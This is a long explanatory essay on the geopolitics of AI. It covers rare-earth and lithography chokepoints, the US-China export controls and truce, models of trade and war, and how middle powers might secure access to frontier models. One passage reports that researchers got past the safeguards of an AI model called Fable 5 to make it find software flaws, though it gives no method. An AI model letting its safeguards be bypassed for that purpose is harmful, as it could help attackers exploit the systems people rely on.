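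PabloAMC would reply that political rights themselves depend on economic need. A government funded mainly by a few AI companies might keep elections, but it could, for example, move decisions about data centres from towns to a national agency or treat more public votes as advisory, as Joliet's already was.

Pensioners are only a partial answer to this, because they live among workers whom the state still needs, and those workers expect to retire one day and want the same benefits. Nobody knows how secure a whole population's rights would be if the state needed almost none of its people.

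The 2026 elections show that voters can defeat a rich industry while people still do most of the work, pay much of the tax and staff the police and army. They can't show whether voters could still do so if that changed.

If such victories are likely to become harder to win, voters should use their power now to secure things that would be hard to take away later. A local ban keeps a data centre out of one town but gives its residents no share of what AI earns elsewhere. The tax guarantee that DeForest negotiated would have given its residents a small share. A permanent public stake in AI companies would be worth much more, but a state or national government would probably have to negotiate it, and a later government could still sell it.

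## Rare earths, chip equipment and the cost of conflict between the United States and China

A government can sometimes cut off parts that a whole industry needs by using a chokepoint, a bottleneck in international supply that one country or a few firms control. The United States and its allies control the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. China controls the refining of rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and the production of the strong magnets that contain them. In 2025 each side restricted supplies the other needed, and both then made concessions.

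### Chip machines that only one company makes

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, a process called lithography. Shorter wavelengths can print finer circuits. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light, and "immersion" models sharpen the image by passing the light through a layer of water. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light. They make it by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and focus it with mirrors because glass would absorb it.

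The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of commercial EUV machines and has 98.7 per cent of the market for immersion DUV, according to Low, Turner and Dean (2026) in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Without EUV, Chinese chipmakers cannot get far beyond the 7-nanometre generation of chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC began producing in 2018. TSMC now makes 2-nanometre chips.

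Low and colleagues expect China to use its own immersion DUV machines for large-scale production of 7-nanometre chips in the mid-2030s, and its own EUV machines for more advanced chips in the late 2030s. They start from the history of ASML, which shipped its first experimental EUV machine in 2006. Chipmakers did not use the technology commercially until 2019. One company's experience is weak evidence, and China has the advantage of knowing which design works. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicts faster progress, with China having fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030.

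China has begun producing immersion DUV machines, Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. But James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that Chinese toolmakers are aiming for only five a year, against ASML's 130, and that China's EUV prototype has not made any chips. In October a Shanghai start-up unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source, whereas ASML needed about 250 watts for mass production. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that the light source is three to five years from mass production. This is consistent with the later dates that Low and colleagues give, because the rest of the machine would still need years of testing with chipmakers.

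### Why China refines almost all rare earths

Rare earths are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another because they react so similarly. Refiners dissolve the ore in acid and mix it with a solvent that absorbs one element slightly more readily than another. They may have to repeat this hundreds of times to get a pure product. Manufacturers then turn some of the metals, mainly neodymium, into magnets. Adding a little dysprosium or terbium keeps a magnet strong when it gets hot, as it does in the motor of an electric car.

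| Chokepoint | Who controls it | Time needed to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | Until the late 2030s for China |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML, 98.7% | Until the mid-2030s for China |
| Rare-earth refining | China, over 90% | A few years for one plant, longer for the whole market |
| Rare-earth magnets | China, about 94% in 2024 | About three years for a large factory |

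The refining figure comes from Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) and the magnet figure from the International Energy Agency. The estimate for a magnet factory is based on MP Materials, an American company in which the US Defense Department agreed in July 2025 to invest $400 million. The company plans to open a large magnet factory in 2028, which would bring its total capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year.

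Other countries already know how to refine rare earths and make magnets, but their main difficulty is matching China's prices. The Defense Department therefore guaranteed MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years, well above the market price at the time. China, by contrast, could not get an EUV machine next year by guaranteeing a price.

### How the two sides used their chokepoints

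The United States acted first, pressing the Dutch government in 2019 to stop ASML from supplying an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, and China has not been able to import one since, according to Low and colleagues. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and it has widened the restrictions several times since, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. China could still buy many older machines, and imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024.

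In April 2025, after the United States imposed large new tariffs, China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and of magnets containing them. Its magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it could not get enough magnets. Elon Musk said the controls had also affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot.

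Washington responded by restricting exports of chip-design software and jet-engine technology. It lifted those restrictions in the summer, when China agreed to approve more rare-earth licences. In July it also let the American chip designer Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, an AI chip it had blocked in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was part of the agreement on magnets. His statement is the clearest evidence that China used its control of rare earths to loosen American controls on chips.

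In late September the United States extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted companies. China announced much broader controls on 9 October. They added five more rare earths and covered industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). For the first time, they also applied to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. A foreign manufacturer could have needed China's permission to export a product if those materials made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the product's value. Chinese officials would have reviewed applications involving advanced chips, or AI with possible military uses, case by case.

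Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff. Three weeks after the Chinese announcement, he met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea and they agreed to a truce.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Controls suspended for a year | The extension of the blacklist, and port fees on Chinese ships | The October rare-earth controls, and a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
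| Tariffs and purchases | Halved one tariff from 20% to 10% | Promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028 |
| Controls kept | Most restrictions on AI chips and chipmaking machines | The licences introduced in April 2025 |

Each side mostly gave up measures it had recently introduced. China's October rules had barely begun to take effect, so China gave up little by suspending them, while Washington avoided a serious threat to its manufacturers. In December 2025 Trump also said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Nvidia had lobbied hard for permission, so it is unclear how much the rare-earth threat contributed to his decision.

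China's control over rare earths was useful in these talks because it works quickly. A carmaker may have only a few weeks' supply of magnets, and a missing magnet can stop a production line. Losing access to new AI chips hurts China more slowly, because the chips it already has keep working and the damage builds up over years as its competitors install better ones.

The two governments also had different aims for their export controls, which matters because a control gives leverage only if the government is willing to lift it. The United States restricts chips mainly to slow China's progress in AI, and it would lose that benefit if it traded the restrictions away. China gains less from keeping magnets out of American cars, so it can offer to sell them again in exchange for concessions.

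### An uneasy truce in late 2026

China's suspension of the October rules was due to end on 10 November 2026. On 9 November, China extended it to 10 January 2027. Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) had warned that the controls would return automatically if the truce lapsed, and could halt production of goods from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets. Later that month, China also extended its suspension of controls on some other minerals. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) gives two end dates for this extension, 27 January and "through 2027".

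The April 2025 licences remain in force. Rare-earth shipments are still far below pre-dispute levels, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). China is on track to buy this year's promised soybeans, but has bought only a fraction of the other farm goods it promised. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, said that China had learned to keep its promises step by step. If it delivered everything at once, it would have less to withhold in the next dispute.

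The United States tightened its chip controls during the truce. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent time on one in another country, a practice that Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) calls remote access. A rule restricting this took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Judging by Nvidia's published specifications, the limit is equivalent to about 760 of its H100 chips.

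The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. Morrison Foerster says the US government is worried that chips could reach China through those countries. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

### How a network becomes a weapon

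In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how business networks can give governments coercive power. International networks often grow around a few hubs, because joining a large hub is cheaper or more useful than building a new one. Companies usually create these hubs for commercial reasons, but a government with legal authority over a hub can later use it to watch other countries' transactions (the "panopticon effect") or to cut countries off (the "chokepoint effect").

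One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company whose messaging system lets banks arrange international payments. The United States used SWIFT's data to trace terrorist funding after the September 2001 attacks. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. SWIFT's members had built the system to send messages efficiently, and few alternatives existed when governments decided to use it against Iran.

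A country can host a hub without fully controlling it. ASML is Dutch, but its machines contain American technology, including light sources made in San Diego, and American export law can apply to that technology abroad. Farrell and Newman's account helps explain why the United States can influence what a Dutch company sells to China. In October 2025 China tried to control its rare earths abroad in the same way. Its licences also have a panopticon effect, because applicants must disclose who will use the materials and for what purpose.

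The United States may soon go further with the proposed Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would press allies to match American restrictions or face American restrictions on their companies. The bill would target sales and servicing of ASML's immersion DUV machines in China, as Ma (2026) explains in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

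The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, is working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passes, he will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the European Union. The Netherlands could in theory withhold EUV machines from American factories, but that would badly damage ASML and its suppliers. It would also be a drastic step against an ally that helps defend the Netherlands.

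### Using a chokepoint encourages others to replace it

China appeared to use rare earths as a chokepoint in a 2010 dispute with Japan. That September, a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the boat's captain. Traders soon reported that China had stopped shipping rare earths to Japan. Japan released the captain within weeks. China denied imposing an embargo, and the researchers Amy King and Shiro Armstrong have questioned whether Japanese trade data show one.

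Japan prepared for another cut-off anyway. State-backed investors provided $250 million to Lynas, an Australian company that mines rare earths and refines them in Malaysia. Manufacturers found ways to use less of the scarcest metals. Japan, the United States and the European Union also won a World Trade Organization case against China's export quotas in 2014, and China then abolished them. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent over the following decade.

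US Geological Survey figures show how the world market changed.

| | 2010 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's mine production, tonnes | 130,000 | 140,000 | 270,000 |
| China's share of world mine production | 97% | 58% | 69% |

China lost much of its share of rare earth mining in ten years, then regained some of it by nearly doubling production. It also kept most of the refining. For years, the main American mine sent its ore to China for processing. The mine's previous owner, Molycorp, went bankrupt in 2015 after prices fell. Because China still dominated refining, it could use rare earths as a chokepoint again in 2025, even though its hold on mining had weakened.

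Customers look for other suppliers after a cut-off and later lose interest in them because their estimate of the risk rises and then falls. Suppose a manufacturer would have to pay an extra 30 a year to use a supplier outside China, and would lose 200 if China cut it off. If it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a cut-off each year, its expected annual loss is 10, so it keeps buying from China. If a cut-off then raises its estimate to 25 per cent, the expected loss is 50 and it switches. When relations improve and the estimate falls to 10 per cent, the expected loss is 20, so buying from China makes sense again.

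A truce can therefore help preserve a chokepoint. The guaranteed price for MP Materials is meant to prevent this by letting the company keep producing even if China sells rare earths cheaply for several years.

ASML makes a similar argument about its own machines. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to Zhang (2026) in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. ASML has an interest in this conclusion because it expects China to provide about a fifth of its sales in 2026, down from a third in 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026).

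It is still reasonable to argue that blocking equipment sales encourages Chinese innovation, because a Chinese chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to help a local company fix an unreliable machine. But China has wanted its own machines for years and would probably continue its programme even if all restrictions ended. Blocking sales would also limit China's production of 7-nanometre chips immediately, while any extra innovation would take years to make up for the loss. The best policy depends on how much the United States values those years. If the most important advances in AI come before the mid-2030s, blocking sales could be worth it even if it helps China replace foreign machines sooner.

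### Does trade prevent war?

If China made its own lithography machines and the United States made its own magnets, each country would be safer from economic pressure but would have fewer reasons to avoid a war. Many people have hoped that countries that trade heavily would not fight, because each would lose too much.

Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig tested whether trade prevents war in *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), using data on military conflicts between 1950 and 2000. They found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded more with each other, but more likely to fight if they traded more with the rest of the world. Trade with other countries gives each side other suppliers if war cuts off the enemy's goods.

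Suppose a war would stop country A from buying goods worth 10 units from country B. If A has no other supplier, it might lose 8 units. If it buys similar goods from several countries, it might lose only 2. Trade has made A richer in both cases, but A has less reason to avoid fighting B in the second. When American companies buy rare earths from Australia instead of China, they reduce both China's leverage and the economic cost of a war with China.

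Trade can also create political conflict. CNA (2026) points out that trade with China greatly benefited the United States as a whole but concentrated losses on some workers and industries. Anger over these losses encouraged nationalism and protectionism. A country can therefore gain from trade overall and still elect leaders who are more hostile to its trading partner.

### Estimating what peace costs

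*The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) extends the 2008 model to cover trade in parts as well as finished goods, and uses it to estimate how trade has changed bargaining between the United States and China.

In the model, two countries try to settle a dispute peacefully. War would reduce each country's consumption, and both sides can use trade data to estimate the loss fairly well. But each leader also has private information about how bad, or how rewarding, a war would be. Both leaders announce a cost of war, and the one who announces the higher cost makes a concession worth half the difference. The concession could be territory, access to resources or something less tangible, such as prestige.

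Each leader has a reason to understate the cost, because the country that seems less afraid of war gets better terms. If both understate it too much, no agreement seems possible and they fight, even though peace would have been better for them jointly. In the model, the chance of a peaceful settlement is

((A's cost of war + B's cost of war) / η)²,

up to a maximum of 100 per cent. The term η measures how much the leaders don't know about each other. On average, A's concession to B is

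(A's cost of war − B's cost of war) / 2.

The chance of peace depends on the sum of the two costs, while bargaining power depends on the difference between them. Suppose η is 28 and A decides to buy less from B.

| | Before | After A buys less from B |
|---|---|---|
| A's cost of war | 16 | 14 |
| B's cost of war | 12 | 11 |
| A's average concession | 2 | 1.5 |
| Chance of peace | 100% | 80% |

A now concedes less when the two countries settle, but has a one in five chance of going to war. Under the formula for losses in an actual war, A loses about 4 on average. Its expected loss from the dispute is therefore 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4, or about 2, almost exactly the same as before. If A's leaders had ignored the higher risk of war, they would have thought the policy reduced their losses by a quarter. Mayer and colleagues call this dilemma the fragmentation paradox.

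The loss of 4 is much lower than the 14 in the table because leaders in the model go to war only when they privately expect unusually small losses or large rewards. Their private rewards can include prestige and personal glory, and citizens who do not share in those would still lose the full 14. The model may therefore understate the harm of war to the people who live through it.

Mayer and colleagues applied the model to OECD trade data from 1995 to 2020. They assumed that a conventional war would reduce each country's output by 13 per cent and make trade much more expensive, especially between the two enemies. They left out deaths and other losses of workers. The estimated cost to the United States was highest in 2014, at 14.4 per cent of consumption. Trade accounted for only about 1.3 percentage points of this, and damage to production for nearly all the rest.

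According to the model, China would have had to make concessions worth about 0.2 per cent of American consumption to settle a dispute peacefully in the mid-1990s. By 2015 this American advantage had practically disappeared, as Americans came to depend more on Chinese goods. The concessions are inferred from what the two countries would have agreed to in the model, rather than observed directly.

Mayer and colleagues then simulated a 25 per cent increase in the cost of sending Chinese goods to the United States, starting from 2018. American imports from China fell from $556 billion to $192 billion. The cost of war fell for both countries. China's fell because lower demand for its exports reduced its wages and led it to buy fewer American goods. Since the two costs fell by similar amounts, the concessions hardly changed and the United States gained almost no bargaining power. The chance of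 a peaceful settlement, however, dropped from 100 per cent to about 97 per cent.

In the model, a tariff can still benefit the United States because it lowers the price that Chinese exporters receive and raises revenue. The best increase in trade costs is 13 per cent if the model ignores war, but 8 per cent if it includes war and peace was initially certain. The best increase reaches 13 per cent again only if the initial chance of settling a dispute peacefully is below 60 per cent, when preparing for war matters more than avoiding it.

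These results depend on η, which Mayer and colleagues could not measure. They chose a value that made peace certain in 2018 and then tried others. They suggest that governments could use intelligence reports to choose a better value, but such reports can be wrong in the same ways as the leaders in the model.

The model is also poorly suited to chokepoints, because it measures dependence mainly by how much a country spends in each broad industry. Americans spend very little on rare earths, but a shortage can stop production worth thousands of times more. If the model included such shortages, trade would probably account for more than 1.3 points of the cost of war. Building substitutes would then do more to improve a country's bargaining position, but could also increase the risk of war by more.

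### Would conquest pay after AGI?

AGI could change the incentives for war even between countries that do not depend on each other. Trade has usually been more profitable than conquest, partly because the workers in a captured factory may flee, resist or do their jobs badly. If machines did nearly all the work, an invader could seize land, minerals and data centres and use its own AI to exploit them, without needing the population.

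Suppose people's work provides 60 per cent of a country's income and property provides 40 per cent. An invader that captured all the property but could extract only a tenth of the value of the work would gain 46 per cent of the country's income. In Restrepo's example, compute produced 990 and labour produced 10, so the same invader would gain 991 out of 1,000. The argument holds even if wages don't fall, as long as they become a tiny part of income.

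History only partly supports the idea that conquest fails because people are hard to exploit. Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) found that Nazi Germany extracted a great deal from the industrial countries it occupied in western Europe. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 is closer to the situation after AGI, because most of Kuwait's wealth was oil. The oil attracted Iraq, but it also gave other countries a reason to intervene. Iraq took Kuwait within days, but an international coalition drove it out seven months later, and retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells.

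Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to expect that large countries would still avoid such wars. If an invader produces 10,000 a year, a 10 per cent chance of losing all of it to nuclear retaliation is an average loss of 1,000, more than the 991 it could gain. Nuclear deterrence protects countries without nuclear weapons only if an ally is willing to risk its own cities for them, and an ally might become less willing if it no longer needed their goods. AI could also weaken deterrence by making submarines easier to find or missiles easier to intercept, though nobody knows whether it will.

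Defenders can also destroy what an invader wants. Data centres and chip factories are fragile, and their owners can erase the software. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. Land and mineral deposits are much harder to destroy, so this option gives more protection to a country whose wealth is in computers than to one that depends on minerals.

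If China captured TSMC's plants in working order, it could not keep the most advanced ones running for long without parts and maintenance from ASML and specialised chemicals from Japanese companies. An American attack on China would put at risk the supply of magnets that American missiles need. These chokepoints discourage war only while they last, and Low and colleagues forecast that China will depend on foreign EUV machines until the late 2030s.

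That creates a risk of war before anyone has AGI. James Fearon pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that two countries may fight even when a deal would be better for both, because neither can trust the other to keep it once the balance of power changes. The poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model distrust the elite's promises for the same reason. A country that expects to lose its chokepoint, or to fall far behind in AI, might decide to fight while it still has a chance of winning. A treaty could reduce this fear if each side could check that the other was complying. AI might make checking easier, but each government would first have to trust the AI that did it.

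## Access to leading AI models for countries that do not build them

The United States can withhold AI models as well as the chips that run them. Several times in 2026, it delayed or blocked foreign access to frontier models, the most capable AI models at the time. Most restrictions lasted only weeks, but they gave middle powers a reason to consider what they could offer, or threaten to withhold, in return for dependable access.

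### The restrictions of 2026

In early April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It released the model only to members of a programme meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners, all based in the United States, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. The essay in Asterisk says that the first list included no foreign companies or governments, but CPO Magazine reports that selected British organisations had access before the rest of Europe.

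Anthropic then wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, but the White House objected, citing security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials believed that Anthropic had less compute than its competitors (The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*). Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)). About a month later, on 2 June, it extended access to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)).

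On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to AI models. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can choose to give the government a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to select those partners. A draft from May would have allowed 90 days instead of 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

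The most severe restriction came ten days later, on 12 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that two models it had released on 9 June were now subject to export controls (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). These were Claude Fable 5, released to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was released to selected partners. The order covered every foreign national, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

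The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Anthropic says several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It trained a filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but the quick reversal suggests officials accepted at least part of its case.

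| Restriction | Who went without | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Limited release of Mythos Preview | Almost all foreign organisations | About eight weeks, until the June expansion |
| Early access for the US government | Other trusted partners | Up to 30 days for each model, if the developer agrees |
| Export controls on Fable 5 | Foreign nationals by law, everyone in practice | 12 June to 1 July |
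| Export controls on Mythos 5 | The same | Until 26 June for some American organisations, longer for foreign ones |
| Request to hold new models back from British testers | Britain's AI Security Institute | About two and a half weeks, until 11 October |

The last of these affected Britain, one of Washington's closest allies. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "Because they're American companies". The administration then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

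Foreign customers can now buy Fable 5 again, but access to the most restricted models depends largely on the US government. In July CNBC reported that the administration had begun to decide which companies could use new frontier models before their release, though a White House official denied that the administration approved releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). By mid-October the government had not published its framework. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear whether the rules stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

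No public evidence suggests that Washington wanted concessions from its allies in return for lifting these restrictions, but it showed that it could cut off their access within hours. The June order also hurt the United States, because American customers lost Fable 5 too. If AI companies learn to verify nationality, a future ban could affect only foreigners, which would make a threat to impose one more credible.

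### When a short delay matters

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, worries in his Asterisk essay about what would happen if foreign companies always received new models about two months late. If the best AI makes its users 3 per cent more productive each year, a two-month delay leaves American companies only 0.5 per cent ahead. If AI doubled productivity every year, the same delay would put them 12 per cent ahead.

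In both cases the lead stays the same size from year to year. It grows only if being ahead helps American companies improve faster, for example by letting them patent discoveries first or learn from products their competitors have not yet built. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, Leicht accepts that a few months matter little as long as a new product still takes two years to manufacture. In cyberattacks and financial trading, where one AI competes directly against another, even a short delay could be a serious disadvantage.

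### Leicht's strategy: supply what AI cannot do without

In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht advises middle powers not to compete in building models. Leicht recommends that each country instead find an industry that limits how much AI can achieve in the real world, and expand it quickly. Some of these industries are upstream and supply what AI developers need, such as Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory chips. Others, such as factories, robots and laboratories, are downstream and turn AI's ideas into useful things. Leicht adds that the industry should matter in the competition between the United States and China, so that the US government has a strategic reason to share American models.

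He thinks of AI as a multiplier. Suppose American factories can produce 100, allied factories can produce 60, and the best AI triples any factory's output. If the United States keeps the AI to itself, the alliance produces 360 (3 × 100 + 60). If it shares the AI, the alliance produces 480. An American government in a close race with China would want the extra 120, provided it trusted the allies to stay on its side.

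Leicht fears an expensive attempt at self-sufficiency more than any other alternative. A government might begin by requiring its offices to buy domestic AI. If that AI is worse, companies that must use it become less competitive and ask for protection from imports. That protection raises costs for their customers, who then ask for protection too. South Korea and Taiwan protected young industries successfully, but they were growing faster than the countries they later had to compete with. Ageing European economies that shut out the best AI would probably grow more slowly than their competitors.

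His advice on jobs conflicts with what many workers want. He favours the Danish approach, which makes it fairly easy to dismiss people but gives them generous unemployment insurance and retraining. If companies have to keep workers in jobs that AI does better, he argues, foreign competitors may eventually put those companies out of business, and all their workers would lose their jobs at once. A country's best strategy for keeping its leverage abroad could therefore require its workers to give up some of their own leverage, such as protections like China's rules against replacing people with AI.

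### Drug trials and production as a bottleneck

Medicine shows how a downstream bottleneck could work. Leicht points out that if AI designs a cure for cancer, someone still has to test it and build the plants to make it. Companies test a new medicine in three main stages, first for safety in a few dozen people and eventually for effectiveness in hundreds or thousands. These trials commonly take six or seven years, and about nine in ten medicines that enter them fail.

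Suppose a company needs three years to find a promising molecule and seven to test it and get it approved. An AI that found the molecule in a week would cut the total only from ten years to about seven. Suppose also that hospitals can run 100 trials a year and ten succeed. If AI suggests 10,000 promising molecules instead of 100, patients still get only ten new medicines a year. If AI chose better molecules and 30 of the 100 trials succeeded, patients would get 30. Each trial would then be worth three times as much on average, and so would the contributions of the patients, doctors and hospitals that make it possible.

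A country that could run good trials quickly would have something valuable to offer. Patents usually last 20 years from filing, so a medicine that earns $1 billion a year brings in another $1 billion under patent if it reaches patients a year sooner. A country whose hospitals saved that year could ask for a great deal in return, including guaranteed access to the AI that designed the medicine. But if another country could save ten of the 12 months, the first country's advantage would be only two months, worth about $170 million. China, Australia and the United States all run many trials, so the advantage could be small.

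Production gives similar leverage for a time, because a plant that makes complex biological medicines can take years to build and regulators have to inspect it. Governments would find it hard to use this leverage as a threat, because refusing to make a cancer drug would harm patients, including their own, and the public would probably not tolerate it for long. A government could more credibly offer faster trials and reserved factory capacity to companies that provide good access to their AI.

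Clinical trials are a bottleneck partly because regulators require human testing. If regulators began to accept computer simulations in place of some of that testing, countries with many trial hospitals would lose part of their advantage. Each regulator would make that decision for its own market, so a middle power that relied on sales in the United States would have little control over the rules that made its hospitals valuable.

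### Data centres in exchange for access

Leicht also suggests that middle powers offer to host data centres. A country would provide land, electricity and quick permits to an American AI company, which would promise in return to sell its models there on the same terms as in the United States. He estimates that a large data centre now takes 18 to 24 months to build, so a country that could deliver a gigawatt in one to two years would have an attractive offer. Bans on data centres in some American towns make the remaining sites more valuable, both abroad and in American towns that still want them.

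Leicht would rather countries negotiate with companies than with the US government, which can bring unrelated disputes into the talks. He says it brought up food safety standards during talks on a technology deal with Britain in December 2025. A company with valuable computers abroad would also have a reason to lobby Washington against cutting off the host country.

A promise of equal access would not have helped foreign customers during the June ban, when nobody could use Fable 5. It also wouldn't cover models that only approved partners can use. To get those models, Leicht thinks a country would have to meet American security standards and limit its companies' ties to China. His interviewer, Tom Reed, mentioned a Wired report that the June controls were partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the administration linked to China.

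The two sides would also depend on each other unequally. If a country hosted 5 per cent of an AI company's computers and switched them off, the company would lose only that share of its capacity, but the country could lose all access to the company's models. Ten such countries acting together would be in a much stronger position, because they could threaten half the company's capacity.

### Davidson's two-stage plan

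Tom Davidson considers a more extreme future in which an American company develops superintelligence and the United States comes to produce nearly all of the world's output. In a newsletter from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, he proposes that middle powers keep as much economic and military leverage as they can, then use it to ensure that superintelligent AI would refuse to help any country subjugate them.

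In the first stage, middle powers could host data centres and use so much American AI that its makers would lose a large market by cutting them off. They could also buy shares in the leading AI companies in return for guaranteed access, and support American foreign policy so that Washington benefits from keeping them strong.

Davidson thinks access alone might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous. Suppose AI creates $100 of new value worldwide and AI companies keep $20 of it. The other $80 goes to people who own the things AI has to work with, such as factories, brands and expert knowledge. If three quarters of these are outside the United States, roughly the share of world output now produced there, foreigners receive $60. But if a single AI company had no competitors and could keep $80, foreigners would receive only $15. Middle powers therefore have a strong interest in competition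 between American AI companies.

The hardest part of the first stage is having an alternative to US AI. Davidson argues that if the United States refuses to share its AI, the only real alternative is China, and middle powers must be willing to sell China chips and chipmaking equipment. He accepts that this is far from what most politicians would consider today.

Threatening to side with China is also difficult, because middle powers would be telling the United States both that they are reliable allies against China and that they might switch sides. Washington would have good reason to start replacing them as soon as it took the threat seriously. American law can already restrict what ASML sells to China. China may also be unwilling to share its best models, and Leicht notes that Chinese companies seem to be moving away from releasing theirs for anyone to download.

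The second stage is a fallback in case the first fails. The United States would build its superintelligence so that it refused to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Davidson argues, optimistically, that Americans would give up little, since they could still become as rich as they liked. In exchange, other countries would keep cooperating and not attack American data centres.

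Davidson has serious doubts about this himself. The promise would be binding only if the United States could not break it by retraining the AI, building a stronger one, changing the law or bombing the computers. That would mean permanently handing over military and political power to an AI, which he says might "seem insane" to Americans. Other countries would also struggle to check that the promise was real. They could inspect how a company trained the AI, but they would also need to know whether people with other AI systems could still overpower it, which Davidson compares to predicting who would win a civil war.

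In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite solve a similar problem by giving the poor the vote, which transfers real power to them. Here the power would go to a machine instead of to the people who needed protection. If the machine made an error about what counted as an attack, nobody could correct it.

Davidson expects any real transfer to be gradual, with no clear point at which people could no longer take back control. In the meantime, he wants middle powers to press the United States for smaller commitments, such as publishing the instructions that govern the AI its government uses and designing military AI to obey international law. Although these commitments would be much easier to reverse, they would also be much easier to obtain.

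### Does Pax Silica strengthen suppliers or bind them?

The United States launched Pax Silica, an agreement on AI supply chains, in December 2025. The first countries to sign its declaration included Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. The Netherlands took part in the launch without signing, as did Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

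Members say they will cooperate on everything from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and AI models. They also aim to depend less on any one supplier, and to keep sensitive technology away from "countries of concern", which mainly means China. The declaration is not legally binding and does not guarantee any member access to American AI.

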